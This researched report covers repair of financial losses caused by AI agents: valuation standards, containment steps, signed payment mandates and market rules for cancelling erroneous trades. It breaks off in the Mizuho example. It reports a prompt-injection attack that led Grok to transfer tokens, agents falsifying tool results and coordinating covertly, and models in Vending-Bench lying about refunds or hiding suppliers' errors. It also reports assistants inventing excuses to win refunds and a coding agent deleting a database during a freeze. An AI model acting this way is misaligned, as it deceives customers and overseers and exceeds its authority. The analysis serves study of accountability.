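# Making Things Right After an AI Agent Causes Financial Loss

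## What repair can mean after an AI agent loses money

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as payments, trades or purchases, as well as giving answers. During 2026, several American brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges began letting customers put agents in charge of real money. Agents lose some of that money, either by mistake or by doing something their instructions prohibited, and repair means putting the loss right. Repair could restore the sum that left the account, the asset itself, the position the customer would have been in without the error, or something else. A customer who lost shares that have since doubled in price will find a refund at the old price inadequate, while the firm that owes the refund may consider it generous.

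Giving an agent financial authority is simple. The customer (the person or firm whose money the agent handles or affects) connects the agent to an account and tells it in ordinary language what to do, for example to build a diversified portfolio. The agent breaks this into steps, looks up prices and balances, and places the orders. Robinhood, a broker for small investors, opened its platform to agents on 27 May 2026. The agents can trade shares and buy by credit card without the customer approving each transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. They can use only the money in a separate account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* dates the start of agent trading at Public, another broker, to March, and at Coinbase and SoFi to June. The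 Information reported that Robinhood's customers had opened a little over 70,000 agent accounts by early July, which is still a small number for a company with 27.7 million customers.

Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) compared the published disclosures of five platforms and found that all of them place the risk of investment decisions on the account owner. The American scheme that protects brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, so it does not cover losses from an agent's trades. The platforms' terms determine who carries the risk, but the size of the loss still has to be established, whoever pays.

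### Four kinds of failure

Agents lose money in at least four ways, and each suggests a different picture of what should have happened instead.

An agent can act outside its mandate, meaning the recorded authority it has for a task and the limits on that authority. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a crypto wallet belonging to the chatbot Grok. The attacker sent the wallet a membership token that widened Grok's permissions, then had Grok decode a Morse code message containing a transfer instruction. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a wallet, and Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion tokens worth about $150,000. Nobody entitled to order the payment had ordered it, so the natural comparison is with a world in which it was never made.

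An agent can also carry out a valid instruction badly, for example by buying the right shares twice, or by selling a large holding in one order and driving the price down. Here the customer did want a trade, and the loss is the difference between the result of the trade requested and the result of the trade made. A bad result does not prove that the agent carried out its instructions badly. ForkLog (2026) mentions Kevin Xu, a chief executive who gave an agent a portfolio and the goal of earning $1 million; the agent ran 25 strategies and lost everything. Unless the agent broke a limit or made a mistake in carrying out the trades, that was a losing bet, and there may be nothing to repair.

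An AI agent can cause a loss without handling any money, by giving a customer wrong information that the customer relies on when making a payment. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which faced a dispute over its liability after its chatbot gave customers wrong information about company policies. The loss in such a case can be measured against what would have happened if the chatbot had given no answer, or if its answer had been true, and the two sums can differ considerably.

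The remaining kind is deliberate misconduct, such as deception. Hua and colleagues report that, during training, an OpenAI agent wrote a task summary that proposed inventing missing historical data and hiding this from the user. They also cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into a breach of the Hugging Face platform by OpenAI agents. The investigators found that agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Neither case involved a customer's savings, but in a trading account the same conduct could hide a growing loss and corrupt the records needed to calculate it.

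### Halting, correcting and compensating

Hopkins and colleagues separate four responses to a harm: recourse halts it, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from occurring. They warn that everyday speech treats these words as near-synonyms, while specialists use them more narrowly. In AI research, for instance, "recourse" usually means the steps by which a person can get an automated decision reversed. Here, "repair" covers everything from halting the loss to the last payment, but the distinctions still matter. Cutting off an agent's access halts a loss but returns nothing. A reversal, which cancels a transaction so that each side gives back what it received, corrects the loss. Compensation deals with whatever loss is left, and there are five main standards for deciding what the customer should get.

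- A nominal refund pays back the sum that left the account, whatever prices have done since.
- Return in kind gives back the same asset, such as the same number of shares or tokens.
- The counterfactual measure pays the difference between where the customer is and where the customer would have been without the error.
- The promised position is the one the customer would hold if a statement or undertaking had been true or had been kept.
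- Surrender of gains makes a party hand over what it gained from the error or wrong. Lawyers call it disgorgement, and it can differ from what the victim lost.

If an agent pays $500 to the wrong shop and the money comes back the next morning, the first three give practically the same result. They differ when the price of the lost asset changes. The result then also depends on the valuation date, the day whose prices are used to value the asset.

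Current contracts may follow none of the five. Hua and colleagues point out that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability, with exceptions, at twelve months of fees. This cap depends on what the customer paid for the software, regardless of how much money the software lost.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

The standards lead to very different results when applied to one well-documented accident. On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and set it the goal of turning that into $1 million. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named LOBSTAR. They assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet, along with fees from trading in the token, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The agent began regularly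 sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who begged from it on the social network X.

On 22 February a user called "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL, a little over $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent everything it had, which was 52,439,283 tokens by ChainCatcher's count. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000.

An X user named Branch proposed that the agent had misplaced a decimal point, meaning to send 52,439 tokens but sending a thousand times as many. HodlFM (2026) sets out this theory in full. Pash's own retrospective, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash, gives a different explanation. A tool name longer than 200 characters had crashed the agent's session, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent learned from its old logs that it had been giving tokens away, but found no record of how many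 it already held. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them.

Pash's version is more convincing because it explains why the transfer emptied the wallet. A thousandfold error would have emptied it only by coincidence. The figure of 52,439 is the amount sent with the last three digits removed, so it isn't separate evidence of what the agent had planned. On either account, the gift was around a thousand times too large.

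Hua and colleagues classify the incident as a payment outside the mandate, because a recorded spending cap would have caught it without anyone having to examine intent. But Pash had set no cap and had told the agent to do whatever it wanted, so the incident looks more like a permitted gift that the agent carried out badly.

#### Why the reported values disagree

The agent's post put the loss at "a quarter million dollars", and Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, valued the tokens at about the same amount. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*, cited a transaction display that showed $441,788. These totals work out to about $0.0048 and $0.0084 per token.

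Part of the gap may come from when each writer checked the value. ForkLog gives $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 at the time of writing, and a display that reprices old transfers at the latest quote would produce both figures. But Godbole's price data implies about $0.0083 a token some hours before the transfer, which fits the higher value. The published accounts do not resolve the discrepancy. They also report different sizes for the rebound because they measure it from different starting prices. HodlFM reports a rise of about 190%, from $0.0038 to around $0.011, while Godbole reports a 32% rise over a day to almost the same end price.

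All these valuations also multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, but buyers were not ready to take 5% of the supply at that price. The sale cut the token's total market value to around $600,000, according to HodlFM, and the recipient got less than a tenth of a cent per token.

#### Five standards, five figures

Suppose the wallet had belonged to a customer and somebody owed that customer repair. The figures below exclude the roughly $300 that the agent meant to give away.

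| Standard | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal refund | $250,000 to $442,000 | Reported values at the transfer |
| Return in kind | 52.4 million tokens | About $576,000 at the next day's price |
| Counterfactual measure | Nothing to $442,000 | What the wallet would have done with the tokens, and which later income counts |
| Promised position | $0 | Nobody had promised the wallet's owner a result |
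| Surrender of gains | $40,000, or about $6,000 | What the recipient raised, or had left |

Return in kind, meaning giving back the same number of tokens, is the easiest form of repair to describe, but its cost varies the most. A price display beside MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) showed about $0.0013 per token months later, which would make the same 52.4 million tokens worth some $69,000. Anyone buying them back would also pay more than the quoted price, for the same reason that the recipient received less.

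The counterfactual measure depends on what would have happened without the mistake. If the agent had kept the tokens, the wallet would still have held tokens worth $250,000 to $442,000 on paper. If it had tried to sell them, it would have met the same thin market and perhaps raised $40,000. The mistake also brought in money, because it led people to trade the token and each trade paid a fee into the wallet. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, up from $50,000 three days before. pashpashpash does not separate the fees caused by the mistake from those the wallet was earning anyway. Subtracting the whole $250,000 increase from the tokens' paper value leaves a loss of between zero and $192,000. If attention to the mistake also caused the later jump in the token's price, the jump would not have happened without the mistake, but return in kind would still give the customer the gain.

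The promised position comes to zero only because the $1 million was a goal that Pash gave to the agent. If an operator (the business that runs an agent or offers it to customers) had guaranteed a customer that result, it would face a claim larger than any other in the table.

Surrender of gains raises a separate question: whether the recipient would hand over the money first raised or only the money that remains. The recipient put much of the $40,000 into a newly launched token that bore the recipient's name and soon collapsed. According to MEXC, a few thousand dollars remained.

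#### How far the case can be trusted

The loss fell on the agent's own wallet, so no customer complained and no operator had to choose a standard. The tokens had been gifts, so a refund of their purchase price would have been almost nothing. Some observers suspected a publicity stunt. One X user quoted by Godbole pointed out that the recipient sold at once and moved the money to a wallet that already held $50,000. That proves little, and HodlFM found no public confirmation that it was a stunt. If it was, there was no error to repair, and the people with a grievance would be those who bought the token because of the story.

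Some later write-ups are wrong. The question-and-answer section of *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* (Rabbit, 2026) appears to be machine-written. It names the security firm CertiK as the agent's developer and says that the recipient returned the funds. The article's body names Pash as the developer. Sikder saw no indication of a reversal, and the recipient sold the tokens quickly, so it is hard to believe they were returned.

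### The order of work

Repair begins with stopping the agent from losing more money and securing the records that show what it was authorized to do. The next step is to reverse whatever can be reversed. A market may cancel a mistaken trade, a shop, card issuer or bank may reverse a payment, and recipients may have to return money or tokens. Someone must then choose a standard for repairing any remaining loss and calculate the amount, sometimes for thousands of customers affected by the same fault. Repair also includes preparing for future accidents by building agents whose financial actions can be undone and setting money aside for actions that can't be.

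## Stopping the loss, securing the records and deciding who repairs

The first steps are the same whether the agent made a mistake or broke its instructions, because nobody knows yet which happened.

1. Suspend the agent.
2. Revoke its credentials, meaning the passwords, access tokens and card numbers it can use.
3. List its open orders and pending payments, and cancel the ones nobody wants.
4. Copy the logs to a place the agent cannot write to.
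5. Notify the customer, the broker or bank, and anyone else whose money has moved.

Suspending the agent comes first because the other steps take time, and a running agent can keep spending in the meantime. The suspension has to cover every running copy, because shutting down one agent achieves very little when many are acting together. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts METR's finding that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

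Some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after the customer disconnects the agent, so the broker or shop may also have to block them. The customer should keep proof of when they revoked access, since a bank may ask for it. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to keep an inventory of their agents' tools, credentials and network access, and anyone revoking access in a hurry will need that list.

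Orders the agent has already placed also stay open after it is switched off. An order to buy if the price falls to $40, for example, will still go through. Cancelling every order is risky too, because one may be an instruction to sell if the price drops, and it may be the only thing limiting the loss.

The logs should include the customer's instructions, the agent's messages and tool calls, its memory files, and the prices and balances it saw. Somebody should copy them before restarting anything. In Nik Pash's account of the Lobstar Wilde transfer, a restart made the agent lose track of its holdings.

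A hasty fix can make a loss larger. In August 2012 a faulty software update caused the trading firm Knight Capital to flood the market with unwanted orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's staff removed the new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which spread the fault to them. It would have been safer for Knight to disconnect from the market before looking for the cause.

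### Closing a wrong position or keeping it

Suppose an agent pays $50 each for 100 shares that its customer never wanted, and the price has fallen to $46 when the customer finds out. Selling at once locks in a $400 loss. Keeping the shares might recover the money or lose more.

The law deals with this choice through mitigation, the rule that an injured party cannot recover the part of a loss that reasonable steps would have avoided. Lawyers often call this a duty, but neglecting it only reduces what the customer can recover and doesn't give anyone grounds to sue them. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a widely cited summary of American contract law, excuses the injured party from steps that involve "undue risk, burden or humiliation". It also preserves the claim of someone who made a reasonable effort that failed.

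If the customer keeps the shares and the price falls to $40, the total loss is $1,000. A customer who could easily have sold at $46 will probably recover only the first $400, because the other $600 came from the decision to wait. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for British India, applied similar reasoning to a rising price in *Jamal v Moolla Dawood Sons* (1916). After a buyer refused to take shares, the seller kept them and later sold them at better prices. The court still measured the damages using the market price on the day of the breach. It treated keeping the shares after that day as the seller's own speculation, so the seller would have borne any further fall and could keep the gain. Applying this reasoning to software that bought shares without permission extends the case, but the reasoning fits well.

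In American brokerage disputes, waiting in silence can also end the customer's claim. A customer who knows of an unauthorized trade and does not object within a reasonable time may be treated as having adopted it. This rule prevents customers from keeping the unauthorized trades that rose and rejecting the ones that fell. A customer who wants to hold the shares for a while should therefore object in writing first.

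The same rules matter more when the agent has wrongly sold something, since a price can rise without limit. Suppose the agent sells 100 shares at $50 and the customer discovers the sale when the price is $55. Buying them back then costs $500 more than the sale raised. If the customer has the cash but waits until the price is $80, a claim for $3,000 will probably shrink toward $500. But if the operator has frozen the account, or the agent has already spent the proceeds, and the customer therefore could not buy the shares back, the later rise remains part of the loss. The relevant date is when the customer knew enough and was able to act, which may be well after discovery. An operator can limit its exposure by notifying the customer promptly and restoring access to the account.

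Closing the wrong position at once is a sensible default, because the customer never chose to take that risk. But a large holding in a thin market may need to be sold in stages, as the LOBSTAR case shows. Selling is also risky while a request to cancel the original trade is pending. If the market cancels the purchase after the customer has sold the unwanted shares, the customer has sold shares they don't own and must buy replacements at the current market price. When an agent told to buy 100 shares buys 200, only the extra 100 need to be sold.

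### What the customer authorized

All of this assumes that people agree the trade was wrong. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a case where they might not. A customer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order placed through the customer's account, the agent's provider has one of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has one of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

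The gap comes from how customers give software access to their accounts. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. The application presents an access token, and the website checks that it is valid. The customer may have approved that access weeks earlier for shopping in general. If the customer tells the agent today not to buy, that instruction stays with the agent's provider, so the retailer sees a valid token and fills the order. Banks have the same difficulty. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a banking conference in November, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

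The remedy depends on whether the customer can prove that the agent had no authority to buy. If so, it starts from the position the customer would be in had the purchase never happened. Otherwise, the customer may look like someone who has changed their mind about a shirt, and gets whatever the shop's returns policy allows.

Fortune sets out five requirements for reliable proof:

- a verifiable link between the customer's account, the particular agent and the task
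- limits written for that task
- a link running through the whole transaction
- a check before each action
- records that reveal later tampering

For the shirt, the limits might let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything or authorize another agent to buy. The customer would see and approve this structured version before the agent started.

#### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies part of this. It is a shared format for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies exchange during a purchase. Its main component is the signed mandate, a digital document whose cryptographic signature no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The version Google published in September 2025 has three such mandates.

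| Mandate | What it records | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The request in ordinary language, an expiry time, and optional limits on shops, products and whether the goods must be refundable | Whether the customer allowed a purchase of this kind |
| Cart | The exact items, the price and the shop | Whether the shop offered these goods on these terms |
| Payment | The amount, the payment method, and whether an agent took part with the customer present or absent | What the bank and card network knew when they approved the payment |

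When the customer is present, the shop signs the cart and then the customer approves it. When the agent will buy alone, the customer signs the intent mandate in advance. In the shirt case there would have been no signed permission to buy, so a retailer that required one would have rejected the order. The option to require refundable goods is also useful because it lets the customer arrange for an easy repair in advance.

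A signature shows that the customer approved a text, but not that the text captured what they meant. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York", which might choose a far more expensive room than the customer expected. If the mandate has no price limit, the signed record will support the booking. AP2 also doesn't help with purchases made outside it, such as when an agent operates the customer's browser and pays with a saved card. Google designed AP2 for shopping, so an instruction to build a diversified portfolio would need other limits, such as which assets the agent may buy and how much it may put into each.

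The mandates can establish that an agent overstepped, but they also do not determine whether the customer should get a refund, a replacement or compensation for a missed price.

#### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), a bill in the US Senate, would make some record-keeping compulsory. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it shortly afterwards. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

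The bill covers what it calls custodial user agents, which act for a consumer in a way that is transparent, documented, limited and revocable. These agents would have to follow the user's instructions and keep real-time, auditable records of their actions. Providers could not use their contracts to escape these duties. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology would choose or write technical standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority or withdrew it.

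Biometric Update reported that an earlier draft, from June, gave consumers a right to see the records on request unless they had previously told the agent to delete them. That exception protects privacy but can make a loss harder to repair, since a customer who asked for deletion in March could lack the best evidence for a dispute in April.

Fortune points out that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved. In the shirt case, the bill would mostly strengthen the agent provider's record, the one that already contained the instruction not to buy. Any link to the retailer and the payment service would have to come from the technical standards. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not address when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses when a properly identified agent acts without authority.

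### Whether the agent should repair its own mistake

The agent can often do the repair fastest, because it already has the tools and its memory may hold details that a person would need hours to reconstruct. But using it means restoring the access that somebody has just revoked.

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how well agents clean up after causing harm on a computer. It defines recovery as getting from a harmful state to a safe one by a route that people would approve of. In one example, an agent posts a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. A good recovery means deleting the message, checking who can still open the file, sending it to the right channel and telling the people concerned what happened.

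To learn what people want from a recovery, the researchers had a language model write 775 scenarios, with harms to finances, reputation and well-being among them, and then propose recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From those explanations the researchers drew eight qualities:

- how thoroughly the plan deals with the harm
- how closely it sticks to the central problem
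- how likely it is to work
- how fast it is
- whether it prevents a recurrence
- whether it avoids new harms
- how well it communicates
- how far it respects the user's choices

They then collected 1,130 judgments on pairs of plans. People tended to favor fast, tightly targeted fixes, even when these were less thorough or did less to prevent problems in the long term. Speed mattered more in traffic routing, while consultation and communication mattered more in mental health support.

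The judges often disagreed. Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both plans were equally popular overall, 0.15 would mean that two people picked the same plan about 58% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people have different values, but some of the disagreement could equally be noise from people judging hypothetical plans in a hurry. Asking the same person twice would have helped distinguish the two. Either way, an agent shouldn't assume that the plan most people prefer will suit a particular customer. The judges were also reading about somebody else's trouble, and a customer who has lost their own savings may care more about getting all of the money back than about getting some of it quickly.

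#### How well agents recovered in BackBench

The researchers then built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a Linux desktop. Its five categories are financial harm, loss of access, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security failures. Each task allows the agent either 15 or 50 steps.

They compared three systems, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. The plain version attempted the repair directly. The other two first wrote ten candidate plans and chose one. In one system, a second model chose by comparing the plans against the list of eight qualities. In the other, a small model trained on the 1,130 human judgments chose.

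Human judges then compared complete attempts at the same task. On the Elo scale used to rank chess players, the system with the trained chooser finished 45 points above the system using the written list and 120 points above the plain version. Those leads mean that people preferred its attempt about 56% of the time over the written-list system's and about 67% of the time over the plain version's. The advantage over the plain version was clearest when the agents had only 15 steps.

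So agents repair better when they consider several plans and have some guidance about what people value. However, the scores only show which attempt people preferred, and a preferred attempt may still have left much of the harm in place. The study also assumes that something else has already detected the harm, which is a large assumption when money is involved. The Lobstar Wilde agent, for example, believed it was sending about $300 worth of tokens, so it saw nothing to repair. The tasks are also general computer work, in which the size of the loss does not usually change while the agent is planning. Newer models may well execute repairs better, but people will still disagree about what a good repair is.

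#### Whether agents keep refund promises

An agent in charge of repair also has to be honest about the error and pay what it has promised. The best-known tests of this come from Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run businesses. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, a model operates a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance, so every refund lowers its score.

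Claude Opus 4.6 lied to a customer by saying it had processed a refund, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Inc. describes a case in which the model offered a customer $3.50 and then decided against it. Later Claude models did not improve steadily. In May 2026, Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that it found none of the earlier deception in Opus 4.8, although the model also earned less. Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

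The September results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) were also mixed. Opus 5.5 refused customer refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Grok also wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers in its notes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. The duplicate shipments and uncharged goods were errors in the agent's favor, and repairing them would have meant telling suppliers about mistakes they had not noticed.

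GPT-6 Astra earned the highest average, $15,515, and never lied by Andon Labs' count. Andon Labs counted a false number as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it invented the number on purpose.

Falsely confirming a refund hinders repair more than openly refusing one. A customer who is refused can go to the bank or a regulator, but one who believes the refund is coming may wait until the time for a dispute has run out.

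These were simulations with a few runs per model, and a real operator could impose a refund policy. But an agent judged on its account balance has the same conflict of interest when it repairs a trading loss, because admitting the loss makes its results look worse.

Agents can also be dishonest on the customer's behalf. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim window closed. The assistants could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered all their emails. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organizations about the user's mother's illness and falsely blamed it for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user could not complete a bank's identity checks. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member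 of parliament. This sort of help could damage the credibility of a customer with a sound claim.

#### When an agent wrongly says that nothing can be done

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then told him that a rollback to an earlier saved state was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

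The account rests mainly on Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and apologized. The account doesn't establish that the agent lied about the rollback. By Andon Labs' test, that would require evidence that the agent had the correct information when it gave the wrong answer. Whether or not it lied, Lemkin would have given up recoverable data if he had believed it. A customer told by an agent that a payment is final should also check with the bank.

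The evidence supports giving the agent a limited part in the repair. It can gather the records, propose several plans and cancel its own unfilled orders once a person has approved the list. Someone other than the agent should confirm each result against the broker's or bank's records. The customer should decide whether to close or keep a wrong position, because the customer will bear much of any later gain or loss.

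## When a market will cancel or reprice a mistaken trade

Cancelling the trade is the simplest remedy, because nobody has to calculate the customer's loss or choose a valuation date. But the market has to agree, and markets let most mistaken trades stand because the other party accepted the price in good faith and may have acted on it since.

Suppose an agent mistakenly sells 1,000 shares at $47 when the market price is $50. The buyer, a trading firm, resells them a second later at $49. If the market cancels the first sale an hour afterwards, the firm must return shares it no longer has. If the price has risen to $55 by then, the firm pays $6 a share more for replacements than it received in the resale, so it loses $6,000 even though it made no mistake. A buyer that kept the shares but hedged them, for instance by selling a related fund, would still have the hedge after losing the shares.

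Prices also become less useful if any trade might be cancelled. Firms would be less willing to buy in a crash if their profitable purchases might be cancelled later. An easy right to cancel would let careless traders undo only the mistakes that lost them money.

### The American "clearly erroneous" rules

American stock exchanges have rules for cancelling trades at absurd prices. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the country's brokers, has matching rules for trades made off the exchanges. FINRA's *11891. General* defines a trade as clearly erroneous if it contains an obvious error in any term, such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. But its companion rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, bases the decision in nearly every case on how far the trade's price was from a reference price, usually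 the price of the last sale before it.

An agent that buys the wrong company's shares, or buys the right shares twice, normally pays a fair price for them, so the trades stand even if the mistake is obvious to the customer.

A participant's own mistake may not be enough to get a trade cancelled or repriced, even when the price is strange. FINRA warns that a broker's "simple assertion" that it entered an order wrongly, or failed to pay attention, may not establish a clear error. The rules focus on systemic problems that involve many parties or trades. They also exclude trades by criminals who have broken into an account, which they treat as fraud. That exclusion would probably cover share trades an attacker makes through a hijacked agent.

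The customer cannot apply for a cancellation directly. On an exchange, the customer's broker makes the request, generally within 30 minutes of the trade. Off the exchanges, a FINRA officer usually acts without a request, normally within 30 minutes of learning of the trade. Even in extraordinary circumstances, the officer must act before trading starts the next day. A customer who learns the next morning what an agent bought the previous evening has probably missed the chance, so operators have good reason to send immediate alerts about unusual prices.

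#### The thresholds, with an example

FINRA sets these minimum distances from the reference price:

| Reference price or event | Outside normal hours | In normal hours, for shares without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Above $50 | 6% | 3% |
| Five to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| Twenty or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

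Suppose a stock last sold for $40 a share, and at 6 p.m. an agent buys 100 shares at $44. The threshold is 10%, or $4, so the trade just qualifies for cancellation. If FINRA cancels it, the customer returns the shares and gets $4,400 back. At $43.90, the gap is 9.75% and the trade stands, even though the customer has overpaid by $390, only $10 less than at $44. Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee a cancellation, because the officer can consider other factors, such as news about the company or a recent trading halt.

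In a crash, a trade's price must be further from the reference price for the trade to qualify. When 20 or more securities move together, FINRA and the exchanges take the reference prices from a moment before the trouble began. Suppose an agent sells a $60 share for $50 one evening. That is almost 17% too low, well past the usual 6% threshold. If 20 securities had plunged in the same five minutes, the sale would qualify only at $42 or less, which is at least 30% too low.

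FINRA justifies the higher threshold by the number of trades involved, which may make immediate finality necessary. Finality is the point after which the system that carried a payment or trade can no longer cancel it. The higher threshold is hard on a customer whose agent sells during a panic, but because it is fixed, traders know in advance how far off a price must be before a trade can be cancelled. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, the exchanges chose the threshold only after the event, cancelling trades more than 60% away from earlier prices.

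#### Price bands and the 2022 change

Most mistaken trades that people worry about happen during normal trading hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York. Markets now have very narrow power to cancel those trades, because price bands prevent most trades at absurd prices.

The bands set a floor and a ceiling around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. They are usually 5% above and below that average for large companies and 10% for most others, with wider limits for very cheap shares and for some shares near the close. Exchanges are not allowed to carry out trades outside the bands. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

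For years the bands and the cancellation rules overlapped awkwardly. A trade in a $100 share at 4% from the last price could fall inside a 5% band but outside the 3% threshold for cancellation, so the market would allow the trade and might then undo it. The 2022 amendments removed most of this uncertainty. A trade in normal hours now usually stands unless something was wrong with the bands, the reference price or the trading session itself. FINRA can still review it if:

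- the bands were unavailable, or the share has none
- a broker's technical fault caused a trade outside the bands
- the trade took place during an official halt
- the reference price was plainly wrong, as can happen after a share split

For the technical fault, the broker can ask FINRA for a review, but it must certify that the fault was genuine.

The change makes trades more certain, but a customer can still lose a fair amount on a trade priced inside the bands. An agent that spends $20,000 on shares at 4% above the last price has overpaid by roughly $770, and the market will normally not cancel or reprice the trade.

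#### Cancelling or repricing

Under this rule, FINRA can cancel a trade but cannot change its price. Cancellation suits a customer who never wanted the shares. A customer who wanted them at $40, and whose agent paid $44, gets the money back but no shares. If the shares open at $46 the next morning, the customer has missed the rise and can only seek compensation for it elsewhere.

Options exchanges reprice some mistaken trades. They move the price towards a theoretical value, but may cancel the trade instead if the new price would breach a customer's limit price. Repricing is closer to the counterfactual measure when the agent was right to trade but got a bad price. But it holds the other side to a price it never offered, whereas cancellation releases both sides from the trade.

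### Berkshire Hathaway in June 2024

Price bands depend on software, which can also fail. At about 9:50 a.m. on 3 June 2024, Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares fell within seconds from about $622,000 to $185, according to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024). The New York Stock Exchange attributed the disruption to a fault in the published price bands, and Bloomberg's *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch* (2024) linked it to a software update. Interactive Brokers' chief executive, Galik (2024), wrote in *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, that the exchange suspended trading in as many as 40 securities.

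That night the exchange cancelled all the mistaken Berkshire trades at or below $603,718.30, as Fortune (2024) reported. This figure is exactly 3% below $622,390, so the exchange seems to have used the usual threshold for a share above $50. Somebody who had spent $925 on five shares would have lost a paper gain of more than $3 million. The announcement came at 9 p.m., about eleven hours after the price collapsed.

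Other investors lost money when trading resumed. During the halt, some Interactive Brokers customers placed market orders, which accept whatever price is available, apparently hoping to buy at $185. The stock restarted at $648,000 and reached $741,971.39 within 98 seconds, so a customer who bought at the peak paid about $94,000 a share more than the restart price.

Interactive Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel the purchases made at abnormally high prices, and they declined. The peak was 14.5% above the restart price, so they can't have declined because the gap was too small. More likely, they declined because the halt had ended. If the bands were working again, the 2022 rules would have allowed little review of trades made in normal hours.

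The broker then took over many of the trades as a favour to its customers. It claimed compensation from the New York Stock Exchange, which rejected the claim in full. The broker put its loss at about $48 million, including losses on some of its hedges. For the customers it helped, the effect was much like a cancellation, except that the broker bore the cost rather than the sellers.

An agent that reads about a 99% fall in price and rushes to buy could make the same mistake, and its customer could not count on a broker being so generous. A limit order, which sets the highest acceptable price, would have been safer. With a limit of $200, the order would not have been filled after trading resumed, and the customer would have lost nothing.

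### Mizuho's mistyped order

In December 2005 Mizuho Securities, a Japanese broker, meant to sell one share in the newly listed company J-Com for ¥610,000, but instead offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. Only about 14,500 J-Com shares existed. Mizuho tried to cancel the order, but a fault in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's software blocked the cancellation.

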